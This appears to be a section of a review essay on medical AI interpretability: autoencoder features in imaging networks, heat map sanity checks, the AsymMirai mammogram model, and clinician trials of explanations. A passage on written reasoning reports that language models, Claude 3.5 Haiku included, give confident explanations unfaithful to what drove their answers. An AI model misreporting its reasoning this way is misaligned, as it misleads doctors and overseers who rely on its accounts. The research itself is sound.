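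*Mammo-FM* (2025), which studies another mammogram network, also claims more than its evidence supports. It ranks features by their Shapley values, which divide credit for an output among everything that contributed to it, and calls the result a causal ordering. At best, that ordering applies to the predicted risk, not the woman's actual risk. The image features are named by their similarity to text, so the names also rest on association.

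In the chest X-ray study, GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, named each feature after reading 50 examples. A language model then used the name to guess whether the feature would be active in up to 200 new examples. Bouzid and colleagues scored the guesses from 0 to 1, where random guessing would score about 0.5. Only 288 names scored above 0.75, and 7,500, or 46%, scored below 0.5. One of the highest-scoring names was "chest tube placement or removal", at 0.96. A doctor would want to know about such a feature, because a chest tube often means that somebody has already diagnosed and treated a collapsed lung.

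But the researchers gave GPT-4o only the text that accompanied the X-rays, because they doubted it could read the images reliably. The "chest tube" feature might therefore respond to mentions of tubes and not to tubes in the image. Another high-scoring feature (0.93) responds to the word "however" in a report, which is a matter of writing style.

The researchers tried strengthening or weakening selected features while MAIRA-2 wrote its reports. Sometimes only the intended finding changed. In other cases, something else in the report changed as well or instead, or nothing changed. So a name that predicts when a feature is active doesn't reliably predict what changing the feature will do.

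Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, report that ten features could preserve, in the best case, 87.8% of a medical image network's performance on later tasks. A doctor could read a list of ten features, but a language model named these features too.

### The best-tested features so far

The prostate study comes closest to what a doctor needs. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by how its glands look under a microscope. In pattern 3, the glands are well formed. In pattern 4, they are fused, poorly formed or full of sieve-like holes (*cribriform*). In pattern 5, the cells form cords or solid groups or surround dead tissue.

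Three pathologists had outlined structures in each of the 1,015 tissue samples. Zafeiriou and colleagues trained the autoencoder further on 812 of the samples so that some features would match these outlines, rather than waiting to see which features turned out to be meaningful. A separate network then graded the tissue using all 2,048 features, named or not. Because this network has no other input, setting a feature to zero prevents the network from using it to grade the tissue.

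For each pattern, the researchers removed the named features and counted how many places on the slides the network still assigned to that pattern. For comparison, they removed 20 random sets of unnamed features, each the same size as the named set and active about as often. The table shows the results for the 100 slides on which they tried both kinds of removal.

| Pattern | Named features removed | Change in predictions | Change after random removals |
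|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −98% | −10% to +11% |
| 4 | 34 | −54% | −8% to +12% |
| 5 | 20 | −88% | −15% to +31% |

The network clearly depends on the named features, but the comparison with random sets may exaggerate their importance. The random sets matched the named features in how often they were active, but not necessarily in how strongly. The named features make up 3.4% of the total but account for about 42% of the activation in tumour tissue, so removing them takes away a large part of the input.

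The removals also changed predictions of other patterns. Without the features for well-formed glands, the network predicted pattern 4 in 52% more places and pattern 5 in 19% more. Well-formed glands apparently count against a higher grade in the network, as they would for a pathologist.

Using these readable features barely reduced accuracy. On slides from the hospital that supplied the training data, a network that used the sparse features scored 0.728 for overlap with the correct patterns, compared with 0.742 for a matched network that used the original activations. On slides from another hospital, it did slightly better than the matched network on patterns 4 and 5. For this task, at least, a hospital would not have to choose between an accurate network and an understandable one.

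Some of the features' names are unreliable. All 16 features named for well-formed glands matched those glands better than any other structure, but only 1 of the 5 named for dead tissue matched dead tissue best. Retraining an autoencoder can also produce different features, much as different circuits could explain the same XOR network. Over seven training runs, five of the six feature groups located their structures with nearly constant accuracy, but the dead-tissue group's AUC varied from 0.72 to 0.86.

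Other pathology studies test the names given to features more thoroughly than the features' effects. In *Histoscope*, two pathologists, working blinded, judged features of a network called UNI on slides of colorectal tissue. They judged that 82% of the sets of images they saw had a single meaning. That is encouraging, but the share could be lower across all of the network's features, and a feature with a single meaning might still have no effect on a diagnosis. The history of research on single neurons is also a reason to ask whether the pathologists saw only the images that activated each feature most strongly.

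Two studies correlated networks' internal features with biological measurements. *Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders* (2024) found features that were more active where there were more plasma cells or lymphocytes, two kinds of immune cell. In *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), Vilars, Trinh and colleagues compared groups of features with gene activity measured in the same tissue, for 52 cell types and 11 networks. In one network, the activity of a group of features correlated at 0.81 with the activity of genes typical of ovarian cancer cells. Gene activity provides a check that doesn't depend on a pathologist's visual judgment. But neither result shows that a network uses these features to make a diagnosis.

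*Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models* describes an autoencoder trained on more than 120 million patches of tissue from 32 types of cancer. The study uses the resulting features to identify what drives a clinical network's predictions and to intervene on them. According to Vilars and colleagues, pathologists interpreted selected features for this project, and such expert review is hard to scale.

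### What a radiologist could check

In one region of a prostate biopsy, removing the features for cribriform glands lowered the predicted probability of pattern 4 by 0.61. A pathologist can use this information without understanding autoencoders, by checking whether the region contains cribriform glands. She has a specific reason to distrust the network's grade if there are none, and if she finds them, she knows the grade depended on something a pathologist would also consider.

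This is an improvement on "neuron B was active," but research on mammograms hasn't achieved it yet. In the two mammogram studies, the feature names come from marked areas or from text, and neither study tests the effect of a single feature that radiologists have named. A radiologist could still look at where a feature is active, and an engineer could test its effect by setting it to zero.

Even in the prostate study, nobody has explained why the cribriform features became active, because UNI2-h computes them through 18 layers and the explanation starts after those, halfway through the calculation. Kästner and Crook want to know how a network works as a whole, and these studies are still far from that. The unexplained first half matters less for checking one grade, because the pathologist can compare the named feature with the tissue herself.

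Unnamed features are a bigger problem. Removing both sets of named features for pattern 4 left about half of the pattern 4 predictions unchanged, so the network also uses evidence that nobody has described. Some of it is probably legitimate, since one recognised kind of pattern 4 gland had no named features. But if the network used a hospital's marker, that feature would also be unnamed, because pathologists outline glands and not labels. A pathologist who saw only a map of named features could easily conclude that the network relied only on glands.

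An auditor should therefore start with the features that affect the output most and have no good name. For each feature, he could show a radiologist images in which it is active, including some in which it is only weakly active. If all the images carried a small label in the corner, he could erase the label and rerun the network. This could expose a shortcut that nobody had thought of in advance, as Kästner and Crook hope. The method would fail if the autoencoder had no feature for the label, as it had none for the faint calcium specks.

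Features might also help a hospital notice when a network is handling its slides poorly. Zafeiriou and colleagues tested the same biopsies on three makes of scanner. The named features carried 38% of the activation in tumour tissue on two of the scanners and 31% on the third, where the network's grades also agreed noticeably less with those of two of the three pathologists. A hospital could monitor this share on its own slides without having them graded again, though three scanners are too few to establish that a fall in the share reliably indicates mistakes.

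## Whether explanations that doctors can follow are accurate and improve decisions

When a neural network reads a scan, doctors are more likely to be shown a *heat map* than a feature from a sparse autoencoder, which few of them have ever seen. A heat map colours the parts of the image that supposedly mattered most to the output. A language model can also write out its reasoning about a diagnosis. Doctors can understand either kind of explanation in under a minute, but it may not match how the network produced its output, and even an accurate explanation may not improve their decisions.

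### How software draws a heat map

The simplest heat maps show how sensitive the output is to each pixel. The software calculates each pixel's *gradient*, which is how fast the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter, and gives the strongest colours to the pixels with the largest gradients. The two-neuron network has three inputs instead of thousands of pixels, so its "map" is three numbers, each of which is the rate at which the score rises as one input rises.

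| Image | Brightness | Irregularity | Marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, irregular spot with marker | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Bright, irregular spot without marker | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Faint, smooth spot with marker | −1.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Faint, smooth spot without marker | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top row shows the first patient. A doctor who saw the hospital's marker coloured more strongly than the spot would have good reason to worry. But the rates are accurate only for small changes. Going by the rate of 4.5, removing the marker should lower the score by 4.5, but the score falls by only 1.5, because neuron B reaches zero a third of the way through and can't go any lower. Similarly, the bottom row is blank because no small change to that image affects the score, although a much brighter and more irregular spot would. A doctor who sees only images without the marker will never learn about it from these maps,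 because its rate in those images is zero.

Other methods modify this procedure. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many copies of the image with random noise added. Grad-CAM uses the patterns detected by a late convolution layer, which gives a blurrier map. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals as it works back through the network, and its maps tend to be sharp and attractive.

### Maps that hardly depended on the network

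A heat map can look sensible even if it depends little on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a simple test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so replacing the weights with random numbers should change the map. They randomised either one layer after another until the whole network was random, or a single layer while keeping the rest, and compared the maps before and after.

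The gradient map of the two-neuron network passes this test because it changes with the weights. Replacing the weights 2 and 3 in the score with the random values −1 and 0.5 would change the numbers in the first patient's map from 0.5, 4 and 4.5 to −1.25, −2 and 0.75. Software that only traced the outlines of objects in the image would fail, because it would draw the same picture for any network.

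According to a review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues found that the attribution maps from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and a combination of it with Grad-CAM, were independent of both the network's weights and its training data. These methods had done well on other measures of quality. To test whether the maps depended on the training data, the researchers trained a second network on the same images with the labels shuffled. A map that looks the same for both networks can't show what the first one learned about the labels.

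*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later found more encouraging results. For every method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified, the saliency maps changed when the network's weights were randomised. For one of these methods, randomising just the last layer brought the rank correlation between the old and new maps close to zero.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questioned the test. If a picture contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps of that object, because there is nothing else to highlight. The researchers built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these images too, so they saw no reason to prefer the plain gradient based on this kind of test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an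 image classifier designed to produce interpretable maps, which changed a good deal when the researchers randomised its weights. But it classifies everyday images, so we can't assume the same for a network that analyses mammograms.

Passing the test shows only that a map depends in some way on the network. A map could change completely when the weights change and still be wrong about which pixels mattered.

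Another way to check a map is to compare it with the outline an expert has drawn around the abnormality. If the map misses the tumour, the map may be wrong, or it may be correctly showing that the network relied little on the tumour. A faithful map for the first patient would score badly because it highlights the marker in the corner, while software that coloured the brightest blob on every image might score very well. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* points out that nobody knows what the "correct" map is for an ordinary trained network. Researchers can get round this by building test images where the answer is known, for instance by adding a marker to some of them and training a network to rely on it.

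### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran the usual analysis. According to the analysis, activity in parts of the salmon's brain significantly predicted the emotional situations. The scanner measures activity in so many places that some will match any pattern by chance, and the analysis had not corrected for this.

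In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues argue that research on neural networks has the same problem. (Méloux also led the study of the tiny XOR network.) They list work in which heat maps, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Such networks have learned nothing, so the explanations can't be describing anything they learned. One example is the untrained language models that passed a test for following an algorithm.

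Their own example uses BERT, a language model, with random weights. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input from a network's activations. The probe could tell positive from negative reviews better than chance, even though the model had never learned anything about films or language. This is possible because a random network's activations still carry information about the words in its input, which a probe can learn to use.

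As a remedy, they propose applying the same method to random copies of the network and checking whether the trained network does better. With 20 random copies, researchers count how many score at least as well as the trained network, add one, and divide by 21. This gives a *p-value*, roughly how often a score this good would turn up if training had made no difference. With 20 copies, the p-value can't be lower than 1/21, or about 0.048, so a finding passes the usual threshold of 0.05 only if the trained network beats every copy.

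They tried this on three findings about language models:

- For positive and negative reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies.
- For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers passed, and the effects were much smaller than a comparison with guessing would suggest.
- For the locations of places in the world, a different model's final layers clearly beat the random copies.

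The test doesn't reject everything, but it may sometimes reject a real finding, because with only 20 copies, a single one that does well by chance is enough to cause a rejection. The later layers of BERT did show a rising trend for film reviews.

This would be easy to apply to medical networks. Suppose an engineer can detect calcium specks from a mammogram network's activations with 70% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. If he can do it with 68% accuracy from a random network's activations, he has found out very little about what the mammogram network learned in training (the 70% and 68% figures are invented).

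Méloux and colleagues call their test "a very low bar". They want researchers to treat an explanation as an estimate, like the effect of a drug in a trial. Researchers would state in advance which questions the explanation must answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors, then report how uncertain it is. For the two-neuron network, they might ask how much removing the marker lowers the score on average. That question has exactly one answer, and more images give a better estimate of it. But the question of which part of the network is the mechanism may have many answers, as it did for the XOR network, and more data won't reduce them to one.

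I think this is only partly right about how doctors would benefit, because a margin of error on a heat map gives them one more thing to interpret.

 The people most likely to use it are the engineers and regulators who decide whether a hospital should show the maps at all.

### Does a language model's written reasoning match its answer?

Written reasoning is the easiest kind of explanation to follow, but it may be the hardest to check. Méloux and colleagues summarise research in which language models produced confident justifications for predictions that had entirely different causes, and they call step-by-step reasoning "typically unfaithful" to the model's computation. Their conclusion is based on studies from 2023 to 2025 and isn't specific to medicine.

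The medical evidence is more limited and mostly indirect. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 diagnose 20 published radiology cases. When it reasoned step by step, it got 80% right, but some of its correct diagnoses came with incorrect explanations. In those cases, the diagnosis may not have depended on the faulty steps, or the errors may have cancelled out. The researchers compared explanation formats and did not test whether the reasoning was faithful, but they acknowledge other work that found such explanations unfaithful and therefore of little help in verifying a model's reasoning.

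Doctors can't determine whether an explanation is faithful to the network by grading its medical reasoning, because a medically correct explanation can still misdescribe what the network computes. An explanation can also be faithful despite being medically wrong. For example, "The marker indicates cancer" is medically wrong but describes neuron B well.

As noted earlier, leading models could often answer questions about medical images without the images. If a model gives the same answer with or without the image, any image details described in its reasoning weren't necessary for that answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku also gave confident reasons for asking about chest pain, without indicating that the patient's symptoms had barely activated the features behind that suggestion.

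An auditor could test a model's written reasoning by changing the facts it cites. If the reasoning cites high blood pressure as a sign of preeclampsia, the auditor can change the blood pressure to normal and run the model again. A single unchanged answer doesn't prove much about whether the model used the blood pressure, because the other symptoms might have been enough for the same answer. But if the answers hardly ever change across hundreds of such cases, the stated reasons probably aren't what determines them.

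### A mammogram model with a short final calculation

Rudin's solution is to build a model whose calculation is its explanation, instead of adding an explanation afterwards. She is one of the senior researchers behind AsymMirai (Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues, 2024), a simplified version of Mirai, which is a network that predicts from a mammogram whether a woman will develop breast cancer in the next five years. Mirai does this better than standard risk calculators, and researchers have tested it at seven hospitals on three continents, but nobody had explained how it works.

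The researchers' main clue came from an unplanned intervention. Mirai needs images of both breasts, but some public datasets have only one, so they filled in the missing side with a mirror image of the other. Mirai then rated everyone as low risk. When they replaced one side with a mirror image in complete sets, it still gave low ratings, even to women with visible abnormalities that needed attention. Mirai apparently relies on differences between the left and right breast.

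AsymMirai uses only those differences. A standard screening includes two views of each breast, one from above and one at an angle. The calculation has four steps:

1. A ResNet-18, the same kind of network that grades breast density, turns each image into a grid of features.
2. For each view, the software measures how much the left and right features differ at each location.
3. It finds the small window where they differ most, which covers 1/25 of the view.
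4. It averages the largest differences from the two views to get the risk score.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the largest difference is 0.62 in the view from above and 0.44 in the angled view. The score is their average, 0.53, which counts as high risk because it is above the paper's cut-off of 0.50. The radiologist can see which windows the software relied on without using a second program. If the window that gave 0.62 has landed on a fold of skin, and the next largest difference in that view is 0.20, she can work out that the score would otherwise have been 0.32, or moderate.

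This simplicity costs some accuracy. The table gives each model's AUC.

| Years ahead | AsymMirai | Mirai | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 16,314 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 8,408 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 5,419 |

Out of 100 pairs of women in which one develops cancer and the other doesn't, AsymMirai would rank four or five fewer pairs correctly than Mirai. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (for one year, 0.73 to 0.85 for AsymMirai and 0.79 to 0.89 for Mirai), but both models rated the same women, which makes the comparison more precise than the separate intervals suggest. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.002 for one year, and below 0.001 for three and five). Whether the explanation justifies the lower accuracy depends on what radiologists do with it.

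Donnelly and colleagues describe three women who had raised scores but did not develop cancer. In one case, an implant was visible in only one of two matching images. In another, the breast was badly positioned, and in the third, the window covered harmless calcium deposits. A radiologist who looked at the windows could have discounted all three scores. Mirai rated the woman with the implant as low risk but put the other two in the 84th and 95th percentiles, and a radiologist can't tell from its score alone what went wrong.

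AsymMirai had a more striking three-year AUC of 0.92 for women whose window stayed in nearly the same place from one screening to the next. This result needs caution because the group had only 183 women, about 2% of those with enough follow-up, and the researchers seem to have chosen their definition of "nearly the same place" after comparing several. Researchers should test it on new patients.

AsymMirai is also only partly transparent. The window shows where the two breasts differ most, but the features it compares come from a ResNet-18 with millions of weights, and nobody has said what those features represent. The explanation therefore covers only the later part of the calculation, as it did with the prostate network. A model that doctors can partly follow can still be unfair. AsymMirai's three-year AUC was 0.63 for African American women and 0.73 for white women, and Mirai had a similar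 gap (0.69 and 0.77).

AsymMirai is also only a partial explanation of Mirai. The correlation between their scores is about 0.7, so each accounts for roughly half of the variation in the other. The mirror images are good evidence that Mirai needs differences between the breasts, but it evidently uses them in a way that AsymMirai doesn't capture, or uses something else as well.

### What happened when doctors saw explanations

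Experiments on clinicians have mostly used heat maps, named visual signs or written reasoning. In the best known, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing patients' breathing to fail. The clinicians diagnosed two cases without AI and then six with it, three using predictions from an ordinary model and three using predictions from a deliberately biased one. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps.

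Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, asked 76 dermatologists to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 16 images each. The dermatologists first saw the images with the system's diagnosis, and later saw the same images with an explanation that named a visual sign of melanoma or of a mole and showed where it was.

Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning.

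The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* covers an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first without AI, then with it, and then with SmoothGrad maps as well. The review rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, including this one.

The table shows how much accuracy the explanations added, compared with the same kind of AI support without them. Intervals that begin with "about" are estimates from the published figures.

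| Experiment | Explanation | Added accuracy, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues, ordinary model | Heat map | 1.5 (about −2 to 5) |
| Jabbour and colleagues, biased model | Heat map | 2.3 (−2.7 to 7.2) |
| Neurosurgeons | SmoothGrad map | 0.8 (not significant) |
| Chanda and colleagues | Named sign and its location | 2.8 (about 0.6 to 5.0) |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Step-by-step reasoning | 7.2 (0.3 to 14.2) |

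All five estimates are positive, which is mildly encouraging, but the three for heat maps are small and could easily be due to chance. The neurosurgeons' accuracy rose more with the AI predictions alone (from 82.5% to 87.7%) than it did when heat maps were added (to 88.5%).

The two larger effects have other possible explanations. The scores of Chanda and colleagues' dermatologists rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, but they always saw the explanations second, so some of the gain might come from looking at the same images again. The researchers think this unlikely because doctors are bad at recognising medical images they have seen before. That addresses memory, but the dermatologists may still have been more practised or more careful the second time. Of the dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

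In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80% against 75%), so the radiologists who saw this reasoning had better advice as well as a longer explanation. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right (P = 0.016). But the advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. In those cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the bare diagnosis. When the researchers adjusted instead for the radiologists' experience and skills, the advantage over the bare diagnosis was 7.0 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 14.9. The benefit may well be real, but 47 radiologists in two groups are too few to be confident about it.

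### Trust is easier to raise than accuracy

An earlier experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), found that explanations increased dermatologists' trust in the system and confidence in their own diagnoses. Their accuracy rose only slightly, and not significantly. The 2025 paper suggests some reasons for the difference: the newer system was more accurate, it showed only its most confident explanation instead of all of them, and the dermatologists no longer had to rate their trust and confidence during the experiment.

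More trust is good only if the system is trustworthy. The imaging review also describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM maps highly for trust and understandability, but a survey can't show whether the maps improved diagnoses. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists found all three formats about equally helpful, although they did noticeably better with one than with another. A hospital that chooses software by asking doctors which explanations they like could easily choose the wrong software.

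Trust could account for part of the gain in accuracy, because people who defer more often to a system more accurate than they are will improve even if they learn nothing from its explanations. The system had scored 86.5% on its test images, better than the dermatologists' average in either round. Among the 753 readings that Chanda and colleagues analysed with eye tracking, dermatologists disagreed with the system 109 times without explanations and 95 times with them.

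### Catching the system's mistakes

Deferring to the system stops helping when the system is wrong, which is when a doctor most needs the explanation. Many experiments don't test this situation. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for instance, included only cases where the advice was correct, as its authors acknowledge.

Jabbour and colleagues tested how AI predictions, with and without heat maps, affected clinicians' accuracy. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps (95% interval 7.2 to 15.5) and 9.1 with them (4.9 to 13.2), so even with heat maps, clinicians did much worse than they would have without AI.

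The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that researchers trained to predict age but presented as a predictor of pneumonia. It gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted bones, which lose density with age, and left the lungs, where pneumonia occurs, mostly uncoloured. Although the map showed this bias, some doctors diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

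Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating, which seems a fair account of the problem. "It looked at the bones" is true, but it needs interpreting, a little like "neuron B was active". Someone who already suspects that the model is estimating age can see at once what it means. A busy doctor has to make that connection herself, and may instead suppose that the maps are always slightly inaccurate.

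The experiment doesn't prove that heat maps are useless for this. The interval of −2.7 to 7.2 points means they might have prevented almost two thirds of the damage, or made it slightly worse. Each clinician also saw only three biased predictions. An auditor who looked at a hundred of these maps in a row, all with coloured bones, would have a much better chance of noticing the bias.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors. Their figures support this less well than one would hope.

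| What radiologists saw | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 25% to 31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30% |
| List of five diagnoses with justifications | 63% to 80% |

Reasoning looks far better than the list, but no better than a diagnosis alone. (The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.) GPT-4 made different mistakes in different formats, so some of these wrong answers may have been harder to spot than others. Errors in the reasoning seem to have made little difference. When the diagnosis was right, radiologists agreed with it 91% of the time if the reasoning was correct and 94% if it wasn't. They might already have known the answer in those cases, but if they were checking each step, one would expect them to agree less often when the reasoning was wrong.

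Giving some doctors a false explanation is a good way to test whether they use its content. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did this for software that recommends insulin doses. The researchers shuffled the explanations, so that each fact about the patient came with the wrong contribution to the dose, and did not tell the clinicians. If doctors do as well with shuffled explanations as with real ones, any benefit must come from having an explanation at all, not from its content. The study's ten cases are too few to settle this, but larger trials could easily include a group that receives shuffled explanations.

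### Has anyone tested a faithful explanation?

None of the experiments in the table gave doctors an explanation of a network's internal parts that researchers had confirmed by intervening on them, as they did with the prostate features. The heat maps of the biased model came closest to being faithful, because they showed roughly where the model got its information, but they didn't show how the model used it.

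Chanda and colleagues' earlier system was a *concept-bottleneck model*, which normally predicts the visual signs first and then works out the diagnosis from them, so the explanation is part of the calculation. But it could learn only from images in which dermatologists had marked the signs, and it didn't do well enough on new images. For the 2025 experiment, the researchers gave the network one output for the diagnosis and another for the signs, which let it learn from unmarked images too. The two outputs share most of the network, so they will often agree, but the diagnosis doesn't have to depend on the signs the dermatologist sees, and changing the output for the signs wouldn't change the diagnosis.

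That change may have helped patients, because the diagnoses became more accurate and a dermatologist can check the skin for the named sign whether or not the network used it. Fleisher's defence of simplified explanations might apply here, if the signs are at least close to what drives the diagnosis. But an explanation produced this way would do little to expose a shortcut, because the network could base its diagnosis on a ruler or a pen mark beside the mole and still report a sign that dermatologists recognise.

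We therefore don't know whether doctors would catch more of a model's mistakes if the explanations they received were both faithful and easy to follow. Researchers could first test this with the biased pneumonia model by showing one group of clinicians the heat map and telling another group, "this model gives a higher probability of pneumonia to anyone over 80."
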